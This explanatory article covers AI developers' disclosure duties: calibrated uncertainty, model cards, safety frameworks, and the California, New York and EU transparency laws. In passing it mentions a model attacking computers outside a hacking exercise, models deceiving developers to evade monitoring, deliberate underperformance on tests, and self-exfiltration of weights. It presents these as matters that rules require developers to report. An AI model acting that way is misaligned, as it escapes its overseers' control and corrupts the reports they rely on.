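# Whether AI developers are obliged to state calibrated uncertainty and disclose the limits of their systems

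## What developers are being asked to do

Transparency obligations for AI developers are duties to tell others what they know about their systems and how sure they are of it. These duties matter most for frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies know what went into a model, run the tests before release, and see failures that outsiders may never come across. A hospital buying the model, a ministry regulating it or a patient asking it about a rash depends largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

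Proposals for change date back to about 2018 and consist of four requests: that developers state their claims with calibrated uncertainty, report honestly what their models can and cannot do, disclose what data they trained on, and disclose how they tested their models and how those models fail. A company can meet one of these requests without meeting the others, and people who support one do not always support the rest.

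### Calibrated uncertainty

Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the claims turn out to be true. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain this with a system that reads eye scans for retinal disease. If the system is calibrated, eight in ten of the eyes it gives an 80% chance of disease are diseased, as are half of those it gives a 50% chance. If only six in ten of the 80% group are diseased, the system is overconfident; if nearly all are, it is underconfident. Calibration matters because doctors use these probabilities to decide what to do. Patients with a 0.1% and a 30% chance of disease are both probably healthy, but a doctor would order further tests for the patient at 30% and would be unlikely to for the one at 0.1%.

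Calibration is a property of many claims taken together. One patient's outcome cannot show whether a stated probability of 80% was right, because 80% is compatible with both a healthy eye and a diseased one.

The duty could fall on two parties, and much confusion comes from mixing them up. One is the organisation, when it makes claims about its models and their risks. Suppose a developer's safety team estimates a 15% chance that a new model would substantially help a novice make a known pathogen, with individual estimates between 5% and 30%. The company satisfies the duty, at least as far as one statement can, if it gives those figures in a release document. If it says in the same week that the model "poses no biological risk", it breaches the duty.

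The model itself can also convey uncertainty by expressing more or less confidence in its answers. Rudner and Toner give several reasons why a model's internal scores are a poor guide to how confident it should be. Training rewards accurate outputs more than calibrated probabilities, so an answer scored at 99.9% need not be more reliable than one scored at 95%. A simple classifier also cannot answer "none of the above", so a program that reads handwritten zip codes must assign some digit to an insect squashed on the page. And a model that is well calibrated in the laboratory may not stay so when the data change, as when a self-driving car trained in San Francisco encounters snow in Boston.

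A company can accurately report that its model is badly calibrated, for example by saying, "When our model says it is 90% sure, it is right 70% of the time in our tests." A company can also have a model that is well calibrated on trivia questions and still make a poor estimate of biological risk. The model's calibration and the company's have to be checked differently, because a model can answer thousands of questions with known answers in an afternoon, while a company makes a handful of claims a year about events that may never occur.

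### Limits, data and methods

A capability limit is what a model cannot do, or cannot do reliably, under stated test conditions. A developer would satisfy the duty to report limits honestly by writing "The model completed 62 of 100 bookkeeping tasks without error, and most failures came where the records ran over several files", and would breach it by writing "The model does your accounts". A sales department gains by overstating what a model can do, while a safety team under pressure to release gains by understating it, which it can easily do by testing half-heartedly. Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model to show its full ability, for example with tools, better prompts or more computing time. A limit found with little elicitation may result from the test rather than the model.

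The request to disclose training data owes much to Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), who borrowed the idea of *Datasheets for Datasets* from electronics, where every capacitor comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Their questions cover what each item in the dataset represents, how many items there are, whether the dataset is a sample and of what, and who collected it and what they were paid. They also cover whether the people in the data knew about the collection, consented to it, and can withdraw. A developer could answer much of this by writing, "We used public web pages collected up to March 2026 without asking their owners, two news archives under licence, and chats from users who had not opted out." It would breach the duty by writing "We used a diverse mix of publicly available data" if the data also included customers' chats. This disclosure doesn't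 require the developer to hand over the data. It also doesn't prove what the data contains, and Gebru and colleagues expressly did not intend a datasheet to verify that.

The remaining duty covers evaluations, which test what a model can or will do, and failure modes, the recurring ways a system goes wrong, such as inventing facts or exceeding its instructions. A satisfactory disclosure describes both the test and the results. It could read: "We gave the model a command line and ten attempts at each of 40 hacking tasks, with its refusals switched off; it solved 11, and in three runs it attacked computers outside the exercise." "The model passed our cybersecurity evaluation" may be true of the same tests, but it doesn't let readers judge what passing meant. Disclosing the method also lets outsiders dispute the developer's conclusions. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*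 cites an independent analyst who praised OpenAI for sharing its biological tests of the model o1-preview, but concluded from those multiple-choice tests that nobody could tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk.

### Obliged by what, and to whom

A professional obligation comes from a body that sets standards for its members, whereas a moral one holds whether or not anyone has written it down. The Association for Computing Machinery, or ACM (2018), tells computing professionals in its code of ethics to fully disclose a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems "to the appropriate parties". It adds that they should take extraordinary care to identify risks in machine learning systems. The drafters explained in Communications of the ACM that they included transparency about limitations in the honesty principle so that it would cover opaque technologies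 without naming them. The code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which Idaho State University reproduces, comes closer to requiring calibration because it tells engineers to be honest and realistic in stating claims or estimates based on available data.

Both codes address individuals, and neither binds a company. The ACM also tells its members to protect trade secrets and research data unless they are evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's rules or the code itself. An engineer who knows that an employer left a failure mode out of a public document therefore faces conflicting principles about disclosing it, and must work out whether the exception applies.

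A voluntary obligation is a promise that a company makes in public and can later withdraw. Such promises are often worded as moral duties. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) uses the phrase "Companies have a duty" three times in announcing a set of promises by AI companies, but also describes those promises as voluntary and a first step towards binding obligations. A legal obligation carries a penalty. *California SB 53* (2025), for example, prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (roughly, a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage) unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Even if a company ought to admit its doubts, it does not follow that a court should fine it for not doing so.

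Disclosure can go to the public, to a regulator, or to auditors and customers, and each audience needs different information. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) points out that regulators need reports in a consistent form. Hospitals, schools and public agencies need to see a model's risks, how the developer tested it, and what changed between versions. Members of the public may need enough information to seek a remedy when a system has harmed them.

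A developer could cooperate fully with the classified cybersecurity review of frontier models that the White House introduced in 2026 and still tell its users nothing. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the scheme is legally voluntary and gives the government no general power to block a release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that officials showed company representatives the final text in August without letting them photograph it, and that the text contained no process for reporting incidents to the public.

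### System cards and safety frameworks

Developers now make most of their public disclosures in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies a particular model and reports the developer's tests, their results, and the model's known limits and safeguards. A safety framework is a company-wide policy that sets out how the developer tests for severe risks and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold.

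The system card descends from the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed as a record of one or two pages. Their worry was bias. Companies had sold face recognition that worked badly on darker-skinned women, and the errors came to light only after people had suffered them. A model card was to have nine sections:

- details of the model, such as its developer, date and version;
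- intended uses, and uses outside its scope;
- factors that may affect performance, such as demographic group or lighting;
- the metrics chosen;
- the evaluation data;
- the training data;
- results, broken down by group and by combinations of groups;
- ethical considerations;
- caveats and recommendations.

Mitchell and colleagues conceded in the template that details about training data "may not be possible to provide in practice". They also assured companies that they need not reveal proprietary training techniques. Disclosure of training data, the weakest of the four duties today, was already the weakest in the template.

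A model card describes only the model, but users interact with a product that adds filters, tools and instructions. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises from data, model and product together. In practice, developers use both names for much the same document, so "system card" here means either.

Governments took up the practice in July 2023, when the companies in the White House agreement promised to publish a report for every significant new public release. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, significant limitations in performance, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The promise applied only to models more powerful than any then available, and it set no deadline for publication. Transformer recounts that Google later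 released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety results. Without a deadline, people could disagree about whether Google had broken the promise.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. In May 2024 sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu, each promised to publish one in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They also promised to be open with the public, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They would share the withheld details with trusted actors such as their home governments.

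METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve frameworks published by December 2025 and compared them. The core of a framework is usually a capability threshold. OpenAI, for instance, rates a model "High" in biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did, and requires safeguards before release. Nine of the twelve companies set capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions under which they would halt development. All twelve described deployment safeguards, some form of oversight, and a way of updating the policy. Only seven committed to testing that does not underestimate the model's capabilities. Without that commitment, readers have little reason to trust a report that a model stayed below its threshold.

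California wrote disclosure requirements into law in 2025 with SB 53. The governor had vetoed a broader safety bill the year before and convened an expert group, whose June 2025 report became the basis for the new bill. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill a very light-touch approach that uses transparency to achieve safety and accountability. Legislators found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that some did not report consistently or fully enough. The law requires large developers to publish a framework and to report on each new model by the time they release it, and it accepts a system card as the report. In the European Union, a code of practice under the AI Act asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers.

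Neither the 2023 promises nor California's reporting rules require developers to give probabilities for their claims or describe their training data. Most of the attention has gone to capability limits and test results.

Beyond this, people disagree about what developers should disclose and to whom. Some hold that developers owe disclosure to anyone their systems may harm. Among them, the advocates Transformer quotes want test results, forecasts of coming risks, and either whistleblower protection or outside audits. Others want developers to state risks as calibrated probabilities, so that people can judge a company by its record. Critics object that giving a probability for an unprecedented event suggests more knowledge than forecasters have. People who worry chiefly about misuse would give sensitive details to regulators and auditors and tell the public less. Opponents of mandatory disclosure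 would let developers decide what to disclose, because they expect a mandate to expose secrets, help attackers, or produce paperwork that changes nothing.

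## What the law already requires

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each turned some of these requests into law. The American statutes mostly require developers to publish documents, while the European rules mostly require them to report to a regulator. Lawmakers have covered catastrophic risk and training data in the most detail and have said almost nothing about calibrated uncertainty.

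### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm briefing *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The enacted text, copied from the official source in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), divides developers into two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers bear most of the duties and all of the fines.

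A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten matters, among them:

- how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses whether a model has crossed them;
- how it applies safeguards, and reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
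- how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs;
- how it manages risks from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets round its oversight.

The act does not set a minimum for any of these. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that legislators received in September 2025, points out that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer could set a threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it, and satisfy the publication duty by describing it. But once the framework is public, failing to follow it is itself a violation. This makes the voluntary promises of 2023 and 2024 enforceable in court, at least until the developer rewrites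 them. The developer may do that at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, and it must review the framework at least once a year.

The second public document is a transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give its website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, state how far third-party evaluators were involved, and describe the other steps it took to fulfil its framework.

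These requirements omit much of what an ordinary customer would want to know. A company that sells a model for bookkeeping must state that bookkeeping is an intended use, but it doesn't have to state how often the model makes bookkeeping errors. The report only has to summarize evaluation methods, and only for risks that the act counts as catastrophic. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

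Earlier drafts of the act would have required more disclosure. The July 2025 edition of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) includes a version that would have made large developers publish their reasoning for releasing a model, along with "any limitations in the assessments" they relied on. The draft applied this duty only to models that would pose a catastrophic risk, and the committee's amendments extended it to every release. The amendments would also have required developers to explain why their evidence led to their stated results. Developers would have had to state in their frameworks how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. The final act contains none of these provisions, including the duty to publish an assessment's limitations, which was the closest California came to requiring developers to admit uncertainty.

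In July, trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked that developers be allowed to rely on existing model cards, with only a high-level summary of evaluations and of any third-party involvement. The final act follows that request closely.

#### What goes to the state in confidence

The transparency report covers only models that a developer deploys, which the act defines as making them available for others to use. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before deploying it. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of these models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies in writing. The July draft would have required developers to publish these assessments on their websites. The final act keeps the summaries confidential and exempts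 them from the state's public records law.

Frontier developers of either size must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals model weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
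- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

These definitions are narrow for anyone who wants to learn about failure modes. If a model broke out of its test environment and into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the damage reached the catastrophic level or the model had deceived its developer in the way the fourth item describes. The committee's July amendments would also have required a report when a model first crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds, but legislators later removed this too. Members of the public may also submit reports, but the office has to review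 only those from developers. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary with the names removed.

#### Redactions, employees and fines

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can therefore usually see that something was removed, but they can't judge whether the reason was good without access to the original.

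The act relies partly on employees to report when a company is hiding something. Developers may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who report concerns to the state Attorney General or federal authorities. This protection covers reports of a violation of the disclosure rules, or of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue the company, and a court may award legal fees if they win. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Legislators dropped contractors from these protections in September, so the law does not protect an outside tester who finds that a company has misreported a result.

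Only the Attorney General can sue to recover a fine, which can be up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. According to the September analysis, legislators had reduced the maximum from $10 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Only large frontier developers can be fined, so a company with less than $500 million in revenue has duties under the act but faces no civil penalty in it for ignoring them.

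### The ban on false statements

SB 53's most direct rule on honesty bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they are implementing or complying with their own frameworks. The ban extends to statements outside the documents the act requires, since nothing in it excludes a press release, an interview or a post by the chief executive. But it covers only these subjects, so a false claim that a model never invents legal cases would fall outside it, though other laws might apply.

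The ban exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The July 8, 2025 draft had no such exemption. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected that the draft "lack[ed] an intent standard" and proposed banning only statements made intentionally, or at least only those made intentionally or recklessly. By September the bill included the exemption, and committee staff listed it among the changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

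The trade groups had asked for an intent standard, which would have required the state to prove that a company meant to mislead people or didn't care whether it did. A sincere executive who had never looked at the evidence would have escaped liability. Legislators instead enacted a narrower exemption that requires both good faith and reasonableness, so sincerity alone is not a defence. The act doesn't specify which side has to prove them, and that could decide a close case.

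In the earlier example, a developer's safety team puts a 15% chance on a new model substantially helping a novice make a known pathogen. If the developer announces that the model poses no biological risk, it will struggle to show that this was reasonable, because its own experts had told it otherwise. If it announces that its tests "found no evidence that the model crosses our threshold", the statement may be literally true, and the Attorney General would have to argue that it misled people by omission. If it publishes a summary of its assessment without the 15% estimate, it may have broken no rule, unless the omission made the summary misleading.

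The exemption also protects a developer that does give a number. If the developer reaches the 15% estimate by a sensible method and publishes it, and later evidence shows that the risk was far higher, the exemption still applies because the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. SB 53 therefore gives companies little reason to fear publishing an honest estimate that proves wrong, but it also gives them no incentive to publish one.

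### California's AB 2013

SB 53 does not cover training data because California had already legislated on it in AB 2013, enacted in 2024. That law applies to developers of generative AI systems, which produce text, images, sound or video. According to the digest of existing law in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), AB 2013 covers systems released since January 1, 2022 and made available to Californians, with a first deadline of January 1, 2026. It sets no threshold for computing power or revenue, so a start-up has the same duty as OpenAI. It also applies to developers that substantially modify someone else's system for public use.

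The developer must post documentation on its website, including a high-level summary of its datasets that covers twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose;
3. the number of data points, which may be a general range or an estimate for datasets that keep changing;
4. the types of data points;
5. whether the data include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
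6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information;
9. whether the developer cleaned or otherwise modified the data, and why;
10. when the data were collected, and whether collection continues;
11. when the developer first used the datasets;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated.

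Several of these topics overlap with the questions in Gebru and colleagues' datasheets, but the statute is much less demanding. On privacy, AB 2013 requires developers to disclose only whether the data include personal or aggregate consumer information, and a company that trained on the public web can answer "yes". The phrase "high-level summary" is also open to dispute. A developer might name each publisher whose text it used, or it might write that its sources include "publicly available websites and licensed content". A novelist could not learn from the second answer whether the company used her books.

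AB 2013 exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity or the operation of aircraft in national airspace, as well as national security systems that only a federal body can use. The act contains no fine and designates no enforcer. The most likely route to enforcement is California's general law on unfair business practices, which lets the Attorney General and other public prosecutors sue companies over unlawful conduct. xAI has challenged the act in court.

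### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its penalties were much higher than California's, at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They replaced the original article with one modelled on California's SB 53.

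The two states' requirements are now almost the same. The definition of catastrophic risk published by the New York State Senate has the same three exclusions as California's: information available elsewhere in a similar form, lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical, so a developer that has complied in California has little more to publish for New York. New York also bans materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk.

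The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) prohibits large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. They must renew the statement every two years and whenever ownership of the model changes, and pay a share of the administrative costs. In California, developers must provide documents about their models, but their right to operate does not depend on filing them.

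Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* says that New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. A short deadline gets information to officials while they can still use it, but after three days a company often won't know what went wrong. Its first report is likely to contain guesses, and would be more useful if it marked them as guesses.

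New York gave its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, broad powers to make rules and enforce the act, including the power to decide what a disclosure statement must contain. The department can therefore make the requirements more specific without another vote in the legislature, and if any American regulator begins to ask for error rates or levels of confidence, it may well be this one. California's legislators, by contrast, struck out the Attorney General's power to change who falls under SB 53 and left a state department to recommend new definitions each year.

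The amended act sets much lower penalties than the original. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the amending bill sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Accredited New York universities doing academic research are exempt.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, groups Illinois SB 315 with the California and New York acts, and with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, as signs of an emerging consensus that developers should have to adopt and publish safety frameworks. SB 315 also requires outside audits, which California considered and dropped.

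### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025 to any provider that places such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Article 53 of the AI Act makes providers give different information to three audiences:

- The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request technical documentation, as can national authorities. It covers the model's architecture, how the provider trained and tested it, where the data came from and how the provider selected them, the computing power used, and the results of evaluations.
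- Companies that build products on the model must receive enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations.
- The public gets a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Those that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two kinds of disclosure unless the model poses systemic risk, the act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

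The duty towards companies that build on a model is the clearest legal requirement to report its limits honestly. It entitles a European firm that puts a model into an accounting product to learn where the model falls short in ordinary use, whereas California's report is about catastrophes. This article does not give the same right to the firm's customers or to people who use the chatbot directly.

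Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The act presumes such risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Its technical documentation must describe the criteria, metrics and methods it used to identify the model's limitations, as well as the results.

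#### The training-data template

The Commission published a template for the public summary in July 2025. The provider first identifies the model and gives the size of its training data within broad ranges, separately for text, images and other types. It then lists the data's sources: public datasets, datasets licensed or otherwise obtained from third parties, material collected from the web, data from its own users, and synthetic data. Finally, it describes how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

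For material from the web, the provider must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it took from them, with a lighter rule for small companies. This goes well beyond AB 2013, because the owner of a large news site can check whether the site is listed. The list probably won't help the owner of a small blog, since the blog will fall outside the top 10%. The template doesn't require a list of individual works, partly because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets.

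#### The Code of Practice

The act states these duties in general terms. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the act, while others must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

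That chapter requires a framework and, for each model with systemic risk, a report to the AI Office. The report must justify the decision to release the model and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which lets officials see what counted as a pass. SB 53 has no comparable requirement.

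The Code also sets standards for evaluations, which should be reproducible and valid both within the test and outside it. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to elicit a model's abilities, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. They should match the effort a realistic attacker would make. These rules address a gap METR found in company frameworks, several of which made no such promise.

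Incident reporting requirements are broader than California's. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody was hurt, and must do so within five days of learning that the model was involved. Such breaches include the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights elsewhere. The deadline is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

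Companies disclose most of this to the AI Office, not to the public. The Code requires signatories to publish summarised versions of their frameworks and model reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive material.

#### Powers since August 2026

The Commission could supervise providers during the first year but could not fine them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, compared with $1 million in California.

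The Commission can also fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. This is Europe's nearest equivalent to the ban on false statements in California's SB 53. The European rule covers incomplete answers and any subject the Commission may ask about, but it applies only to what a company tells the regulator. SB 53's ban applies to what a company tells anyone, but only about catastrophic risk, so neither rule covers a public boast about a model's accuracy.

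### Probabilities and calibration

None of these laws requires a developer to publish a numerical probability for any claim about its models. SB 53 comes close only in its assessment rules. It defines catastrophic risk with exact figures for harm but describes likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". A large developer must describe its thresholds and summarise its assessments and their results, but a summary such as "We assessed biological risk under our framework and judged it acceptable" might be enough. New York has copied these provisions. Under AB 2013, the only quantity developers must disclose is the number of data points.

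The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a provider that ignored probability would not have assessed risk as the act defines it. The Code of Practice builds on this definition and comes closer than any of the other texts to requiring calibrated uncertainty. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, but they may express the estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, and in words or figures. "Unlikely, with high impact" is therefore an acceptable answer. One reader may take "unlikely" to mean 2% and another 30%, so no later event could show that the developer had been wrong.

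No law requires anyone to check a developer's calibration by comparing its past estimates with what happened. The Code does require signatories to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and to consider, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Signatories must also estimate when they will build a model that passes the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and they may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. That forecast will prove right or wrong within a few years, unlike an estimate of the chance of a pandemic. A regulator that kept the forecasts could score them for accuracy, although the Code does not require it to.

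| Duty | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | California AB 2013 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated uncertainty | No probability required; ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Nothing | Signatories estimate the probability of systemic risks for the AI Office, in words or figures; no check of past estimates |
| Capability limits | Intended uses and restrictions, published; nothing on ordinary reliability | Nothing | Capabilities and limitations, to companies that build on the model |
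| Training data | Nothing | Twelve topics, published | Summary with the largest web sources, published; fuller account to regulators on request |
| Evaluation methods and failure modes | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, published; serious incidents, to the state | Nothing | Methods and results, to the AI Office; serious incidents, to the AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation in California; $1 million, then $3 million, in New York | None in the act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

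## The case for a duty to disclose

The reasoning behind SB 53 came from the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after his 2024 veto. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) endorsed no particular bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Under this approach, the state trusts developers, who know their technology best, to design their own safety practices and explain them publicly, and independent people check whether the explanations are true. Bommasani and colleagues treat transparency as a way to hold companies accountable, and warn that it often falls short without such checks.

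A duty to disclose has support inside the industry. Anthropic proposed its own transparency law in July 2025, and argued in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) that interim measures were needed because agreed safety standards could take months or years to develop. When it later endorsed SB 53, Anthropic said that it and other developers should be transparent about how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A year after the act passed, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, called it a critical first step that should not be the last. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who contributed to the report and co-led the California group, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, another contributor, has joined OpenAI.

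Supporters of disclosure make at least five arguments, which start from different premises and don't all support the same duties or disclosure to the same audience.

### People exposed to a risk

Anyone who exposes others to a serious risk owes them the facts they need to judge it. Frontier developers expose the public to such risks and have facts about those risks that the public can't get elsewhere, so they owe the public those facts.

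This duty extends to people who have never bought or used the product. Someone who has never used a chatbot could die in an epidemic that another person started with a chatbot's help. Bommasani and colleagues point out that people can't meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society once companies have deployed it widely, whereas a smoker can at least try to quit. They say this to caution against comparing AI too closely with tobacco, but it also strengthens the claim that developers owe the public an explanation.

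Disclosure can still help the woman even if she can't opt out and is unlikely to read a long system card. She can vote, and she can rely on journalists and academics to read the card for her. Bommasani and colleagues favour public disclosure partly because citizens, reporters and researchers are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm, especially when the government has few people looking for it.

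The principle needs a limit, because almost everything people do puts someone at risk. A driver must take care around pedestrians but doesn't have to tell them the condition of his brakes, because they already know roughly how dangerous cars are and the state inspects vehicles on their behalf. Developers differ from drivers when the possible harm is very large and outsiders know little about it. In those cases the argument supports a legal duty to disclose, while below that level of risk it supports only a moral one. The definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53 is one attempt to draw the line.

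To judge a risk, the public needs an estimate of how likely it is, an account of how the developer tested for it, and a description of how the safeguards have failed. The argument applies much less to training data, unless the data themselves create the risk, as when a company trains on people's medical records.

### What buyers cannot see

Buyers who can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one won't pay extra for safety, so sellers will stop supplying it. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars. Only the developer knows how safe its AI model is, so without believable disclosure the market will supply less safety than buyers want.

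Suppose two kinds of company sell hospitals a tool that summarises patients' records. A careful company tests heavily, so each yearly licence costs it $80,000 to supply, and the tool is worth $100,000 to a hospital. A careless company's licence costs $40,000 to supply and is worth $50,000, because staff have to catch the tool's mistakes. Half the tools on sale are of each kind and hospitals can't tell them apart, so they will pay at most the average value of $75,000. Careful companies would lose at least $5,000 on every sale, so they leave the market. Hospitals realise that only careless tools remain and will pay at most $50,000. A hospital that would have bought a careful tool, creating $20,000 of value, now buys a careless one, which creates $10,000.

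If the careful company can prove what it is selling, it can charge up to $100,000. Proof is worth buying as long as it costs less than $20,000 per licence. The company therefore has a reason to publish its test results even without a law, but the careless company can publish the same words and could raise its price from $50,000 to $100,000. If it has a one in ten chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed $500,000 per licence to make lying unprofitable. Buyers mainly need the law to penalise false claims and set a common way of counting errors, since publication alone would not help them tell the two companies apart. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that many key details are confidential and take expertise to interpret, which is a reason to have auditors.

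*Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, describes a tool that Toronto used in 2022 to predict when bacteria made its beaches unsafe for swimming. The developer claimed 90% accuracy, but the beaches stayed open on 64% of the days when the water was unsafe. Both figures could be true. If ten days in a hundred are unsafe, a tool that misses six of them and gets every other day right is correct 94% of the time. A buyer relying on the developer's figures also needs to know how the tool fails, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

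Hundreds of American hospitals began using a sepsis prediction tool in 2017 after it did well in internal tests. A 2021 study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Training data can matter to buyers too. An Ohio tool for assessing defendants' risk was trained on data from 452 people in that state, and courts elsewhere later used it.

A hospital that uses a chatbot every day will learn its common mistakes within weeks and can switch to a competitor, but it may take years to notice a rare failure. The case for disclosure to buyers is therefore strongest for failures too rare for customers to discover by using the product.

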